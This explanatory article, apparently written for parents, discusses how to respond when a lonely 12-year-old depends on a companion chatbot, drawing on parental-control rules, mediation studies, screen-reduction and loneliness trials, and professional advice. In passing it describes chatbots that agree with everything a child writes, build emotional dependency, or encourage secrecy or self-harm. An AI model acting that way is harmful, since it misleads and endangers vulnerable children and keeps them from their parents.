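The approval setting blocked the app before the girl had written to it, so she could miss only what the advertisement had promised. Madelyn was older, lonely, and already talking to her chatbot every day. A week of tantrums at age 7 is therefore a poor guide to how a 12-year-old would react. Redeker is also the only source for how well her children did afterwards, and she now runs a platform that advises parents about technology.

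Redeker concluded that the controls weren't enough, because a game she had approved showed her daughter the advertisement. The controls would probably have helped Madelyn less. Requiring approval for new apps doesn't affect a chatbot on a website, or one like Snapchat's My AI that is inside an app a child already uses to message her friends.

### Age limits and built-in controls

Chatbot companies' age rules offer limited help with a 12-year-old. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as memory and voice. Parents can't read the conversations, though OpenAI may alert them to signs of serious distress. These controls are for teenagers old enough to have an account, so they can easily miss a 12-year-old who has given a false age.

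In 2025, Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 through accounts that their parents manage, and parents can turn it off. Anthropic has required Claude's users to be at least 18.

Of the well-known companion apps, Character.AI has restricted minors the most. In October 2025, it announced that by November 25 it would end open-ended chat, in which users can talk with a character about anything, for users under 18. If Madelyn was having such chats there in 2026, she had got past its age checks. Companies change these rules often, so parents should check the current ones.

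Lawmakers are also starting to regulate how chatbots talk to children. Redeker reports that New York passed a law in October 2026 against unsafe chatbot features for under-18s, including those that build emotional dependency. When the law takes effect in 2027, it will ban chatbots from suggesting to a child that they are real people with emotions or have an actual relationship with her. That could rule out some of the relational replies that most adolescents preferred in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from agreeing with everything a girl wrote about her friends.

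### What restriction changes

Restriction seems better at reducing the time children spend on media than at protecting them from harm. *Reducing Harm From Media* (Chen and Shi, 2019) combined 52 studies with 74,159 participants in total. Restriction was more strongly linked than discussion to less time on media. But fewer media-related risks were more strongly linked to parents discussing media with their children, or using it with them, than to restriction.

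A limit or a block directly addresses the problem of a chatbot using up a child's whole screen allowance. But if she takes the chatbot's agreement as proof that Zoe is a bad friend, a shorter limit won't change how she reads the replies she still gets, though a conversation about why chatbots tend to agree might.

However, Chen and Shi pooled correlations, and the results of individual studies differ. The systematic review *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* lists two studies that linked restriction to less online aggression by the child, one that found no such link, and another that linked restriction to more contact with strangers.

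Parents also react to what their children do, which can make a useful measure look harmful. In *Associations between parental mediation and adolescents' internet addiction*, adolescents whose parents monitored them more had more symptoms of internet addiction (standardized coefficient 0.185), and those whose parents discussed internet use more had fewer (−0.214). Restriction was not significantly linked to symptoms. Monitoring might make adolescents more dependent on the internet, but parents may instead monitor more closely when a child already has symptoms.

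A Dutch longitudinal study supports the second explanation, at least for restrictions. *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices* (Geurts, Vossen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,928 adolescents, aged 13 on average, in three yearly rounds. It separated standing rules, such as no phones in the bedroom at night, from reactive restrictions, such as telling a child to turn off the tablet now. It compared each family with its own usual level so that lasting differences between strict and lenient families wouldn't distort the result.

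When an adolescent's symptoms of problematic social media use increased, parents set fewer rules and imposed more reactive restrictions a year later. Changes in rules or reactive restrictions didn't predict later changes in symptoms. Repasky's internet cut-off was closer to a reactive restriction, though far more drastic than an order to turn off a tablet.

Geurts and colleagues warn, with good reason, against concluding that limits don't work. Only 37% of the original participants took part in the third survey, and they had started with fewer symptoms than those who dropped out. The average participant began with just over one of the nine symptoms, which left little room for improvement. A yearly survey could also miss a benefit that lasted only a few months. These findings also concern social media rather than chatbots, and a teenager shut out of social media may lose touch with real friends.

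Parents can combine rules with conversation. Wang (2026), in *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries*, used answers from 9,881 young people aged 11 to 20 to sort their parents into three groups. About 40% of the young people had disengaged parents, who did little of either. The rest had parents who did both, either moderately (35%) or a lot (24%). Those with disengaged parents fared worse on measures of well-being than the other two groups, which differed from each other less consistently.

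*Empowering Parents to Protect Children Against Online Risks Through Digital Parenting*, an overview of 33 reviews, similarly concludes that combined approaches work best when parents adapt them to the child's age and the family. Cause and effect in Wang's results could partly run the other way, since a teenager who gets on well with her parents may talk to them more and describe them as more involved. The results still suggest that a parent needn't do everything, because the clearest difference was between some involvement and very little.

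### A two-week trial without phones and tablets

The best evidence on removing screens from children comes from a randomised trial in Denmark. In *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*, Schmidt-Persson, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 89 families with 181 children to carry on as usual or to cut back on screens for two weeks. In the families that cut back, all the children and at least one adult handed over their smartphones and tablets and aimed for no more than three hours a week of leisure time on other screens, including television.

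Almost all the children followed the plan closely enough. Before and after, parents answered 25 questions about each child's behavior and feelings, 20 of which make up a difficulties score from 0 to 40. Scores fell by 1.67 points more in the families that cut back than in the control group (95% interval 0.67 to 2.68), a moderate effect of 0.53 standard deviations. Much of the improvement was in emotional and peer problems. The children also became more considerate and helpful, by 0.84 points on a separate 10-point scale.

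A parent could produce an improvement of 1.67 points by moving only two answers one step each, for example from "certainly true" to "somewhat true". The parents knew which group they were in, had volunteered for a trial of less screen time and had just put up with two weeks of it. Some probably expected to see an improvement, and that expectation could account for part of the effect.

The trial has the same problem as Madelyn's case, because several things changed at once. Children lost their screens, but they may also have gained time with parents who had put their own phones away, which Schmidt-Persson and colleagues suggest may explain some of the benefit. Repasky could have put her own phone away too, and perhaps she did.

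Anyone in the trial who gave up a smartphone also got a simple phone for calls and texts, and everyone could use screens for 30 minutes a day for necessities such as schoolwork and arranging to meet people. The trial therefore supports a break from recreational screen use better than it supports a full internet cut-off that would keep a child from contacting friends or doing homework online.

It is hard to say how much a 12-year-old would benefit. The children in the trial were 4 to 17 years old, and about 9 on average. The benefit seemed larger for those aged 8 to 10 than for older ones, and larger for those who started with more difficulties, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial also ended in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. More trials like it would help. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* reports that many earlier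 trials were short and relatively few included anyone under 18.

### What a cut-off can cost

Cutting off the internet most obviously interferes with schoolwork, which increasingly involves AI. The share of American students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to RAND figures cited by GeekWire. Losing the chatbot's help may not be all bad, since two-thirds of the students in RAND's research thought AI harmed critical thinking, but it is harder to justify cutting a child off from the school's website. Supervised internet use at the kitchen table would avoid most of the problem.

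Losing contact with friends is more serious for a lonely child. Unless Madelyn had a phone that worked without the internet, the cut-off stopped her friends' calls altogether. Her mother's meetups could replace them only on the days they took place. Much of the contact between 12-year-olds is unplanned, like a message about what happened at lunch, and a girl who misses it all week may feel out of place on Saturday. Ordinary phone calls would be a simple remedy.

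A ban can also teach a child to hide her chatbot use. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the share of 12-to-21-year-olds who turned to chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in about a year, and that most of them told nobody. In a survey covered by the San Mateo Daily Journal, nearly half of children hadn't discussed AI safety with parents or teachers. A girl who loses the internet after her mother finds out about a chatbot may reasonably conclude that she should have hidden it better. She could still use a friend's phone or a school laptop, and her mother would then know less than before.

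How much distress a child feels probably depends on what the chatbot meant to her. In figures cited by GeekWire, about a third of child users said that chatting with a bot felt like talking to a friend, as did half of vulnerable children. A child who feels this way may think that a parent who takes the chatbot away is getting rid of a friend.

Some evidence from adults suggests that the loss can be painful. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users complained that their companion had become a stranger. Some described their reaction as grief. Those users were adults in simulated romances, so their reaction doesn't predict a 12-year-old's.

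Most children who use AI, including most frequent users, don't expect to find it hard to give up for a month. According to Education Week (2026), a fifth of 9-to-17-year-olds who used AI said it would be very or somewhat hard, compared with 42% of frequent users. However, the question covered every use of AI, so it didn't distinguish children who would miss help with fractions from those who would miss having somebody to talk to. People also can't always predict how they will feel.

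Before ending chats for under-18s, Character.AI limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over several weeks. Parents could also taper use, unless the chatbot is encouraging self-harm, sexual talk or secrecy, in which case it makes sense to stop at once. There is little evidence on whether tapering is easier for children than stopping suddenly, but it gives parents time to find out what the child used the chatbot for and who else might help with that.

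### What happened when students texted each other

The case for the second step, seeing friends, is stronger. In a trial at the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). One group texted a first-year student they didn't know. Another texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The third wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

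Only the students who texted another student became noticeably less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The Star's *Lonely?* reports a fall of about 2% for the chatbot group, the same as for journaling. For a student with a loneliness score of 40, a 9% fall would lower it to about 36 and a 2% fall to about 39.

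Students did feel less bad after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal. The Star's headline that talking to a chatbot will "just make you lonelier" goes too far. Li and colleagues found no such effect in their trial, and they caution that it doesn't show chatbots to be harmful.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that fellow students eased loneliness more than the chatbot Sam did, even though Sam showed more empathy and engagement. The students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. Students could also invite each other somewhere, and a third of the pairs swapped contact details at the end.

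The researchers didn't test either explanation separately. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which isn't possible with a chatbot, so part of the advantage may have come from having seen each other's faces.

### How far this carries over to a 12-year-old

The trial applies only loosely to Madelyn's case. New students have left their old friends behind and are surrounded by people who also want to make new ones. A 12-year-old usually has the same classmates from month to month, and they may already have opinions about her. Most of the students were only mildly lonely, so the trial doesn't show what texting would do for someone who was lonely most of the time.

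Madelyn's task was easier in some respects. She already had friends, and her mother arranged for her to see them in person, where children can do more together than they can by text. If a stranger's messages can help a little, an afternoon with a friend could plausibly help more.

But the students had agreed to take part, and each had a partner who was told to send at least one meaningful message a day. A parent can't give a daughter's friends those instructions. If Madelyn had quarreled with her friends or found company stressful, a meetup her mother arranged might have made things worse. Meetups might also have helped less if she felt like a burden to her friends.

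Li's explanation suggests that meetups might work best when they give a girl something to contribute, such as baking for a school sale or teaching a friend a dance. Watching a film together requires little of either child. This is only a guess based on a trial of texting, but there is no harm in trying it. Letting Madelyn choose whom to invite would also help avoid pairing her with the wrong friend.

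The students' task added human contact without taking a chatbot away from anyone, so their improvement is some evidence that meetups could help even if a girl kept her chatbot. But a girl who declines every invitation so she can keep chatting may need a limit on the chatbot before she will go.

### Other ways to reduce loneliness

Reviews of loneliness programs are modestly encouraging. Lasgaard, Løvschall and colleagues (2022), in *Are loneliness interventions effective in reducing loneliness?*, combined 128 studies across all ages and found a small to moderate benefit. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* found a larger average benefit across 16 randomised trials, 0.65 standard deviations, but with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 1.26. One of those trials reported an effect of 8.81 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. In the six studies with later follow-up, the combined effect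 was no longer statistically significant.

Programs that try to change how people think about others are among the better supported ways to reduce loneliness. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness* combined seven studies of cognitive behavioral therapy and found that loneliness fell by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, though the results ranged from almost nothing to about one standard deviation. A therapist might help a girl test her belief that her friends are tired of her, for example by having her ask one of them for help. Meetups alone may not change that belief, since she can decide that her mother talked the others into coming.

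These averages combine very different programs and people, so none of them can be used to predict the outcome for a 12-year-old. *Screen-Free Time With Friends to Promote Face-to-Face Peer Interaction* (Lange, Sørensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer test, a trial under way in 18 schools in Denmark. It aims to reduce solitary screen time among 9-to-11-year-olds and increase their time with friends, much as Repasky did. The researchers expected to publish results by the end of 2026.

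The Danish program works with whole classes, parents, after-school clubs and people in the neighborhood. This addresses a problem one family can't solve alone, since other children have to be free too. Lange and colleagues cite a study in which the share of 11-year-old Danish girls who spent time with friends after school four or five days a week fell from 54% in 1988 to 19% in 2022. A mother who wants her daughter to see more of her friends may need to call a few other parents and settle on a regular afternoon.

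Like Repasky, the program combines less screen time with more chances to meet, so even a good result wouldn't show which of the two the children needed.

### What professional bodies advise

Professional advice mostly favors adult involvement over a ban or unsupervised use. In 2023, the American Psychological Association recommended that adults keep reviewing and discussing what most children aged about 10 to 14 do on social media, while respecting their need for some privacy. Its 2025 advisory on AI and adolescents calls for healthy boundaries around simulated relationships and for teaching young people how AI works. The advisory addresses many of its recommendations to developers.

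The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests that parents think about "5 Cs": the child, the content, calm, crowding out and communication. Calm means how a child handles strong feelings and whether she relies on a screen to do it. Crowding out means what she has no time for because of screens. Both describe Madelyn's situation better than counting hours, since she was staying within her daily limit.

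Common Sense Media is stricter, and has advised since April 2025 that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots. Repasky's decision to end the chats fits that advice, but turning off the whole internet goes beyond it. Whether she also followed the other bodies' advice depends on what she said to her daughter beforehand, but the known parts of the Wall Street Journal's account cover only what she did.

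The evidence favors talking to the child first in most cases, mainly because a parent who starts by banning the chatbot may never learn why the child used it. "What do you like about talking to it?" will probably get a fuller answer than "Why are you talking to a robot?" If the girl is willing, she and her mother could read a few conversations together and ask what Zoe would say about them. A parent can still decide to remove the chatbot afterwards. A 12-year-old is below the minimum age for many chatbots, and a parent can explain the reasons for a refusal, as Redeker did to her daughter.

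In a case like Madelyn's, blocking only the chatbot and continuing the meetups would probably keep most of the benefit of her mother's plan without disrupting calls and homework. A parent who has already cut off everything can restore calls first.

### When to get professional help

A child who talks about suicide or self-harm, whether aloud or to a chatbot, needs help the same day. In the United States, parents and children can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and should call 911 if there is immediate danger. A parent shouldn't leave the child alone or wait to see whether losing the chatbot improves her mood.

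Other signs warrant an appointment with a pediatrician or mental health professional. They include low mood or irritability on most days for two weeks or more, marked changes in sleep or appetite, refusing to go to school, and losing interest in things she used to enjoy. A girl who avoids nearly all contact with other children, as Ellie did in the earlier example, may have an anxiety problem that treatment can help. An appointment also makes sense for a girl who is still very distressed weeks after losing a chatbot, or who believes it is a real person waiting for her. If she agrees, the chat log is worth bringing, because it may contain things she has found too hard to say to anyone.
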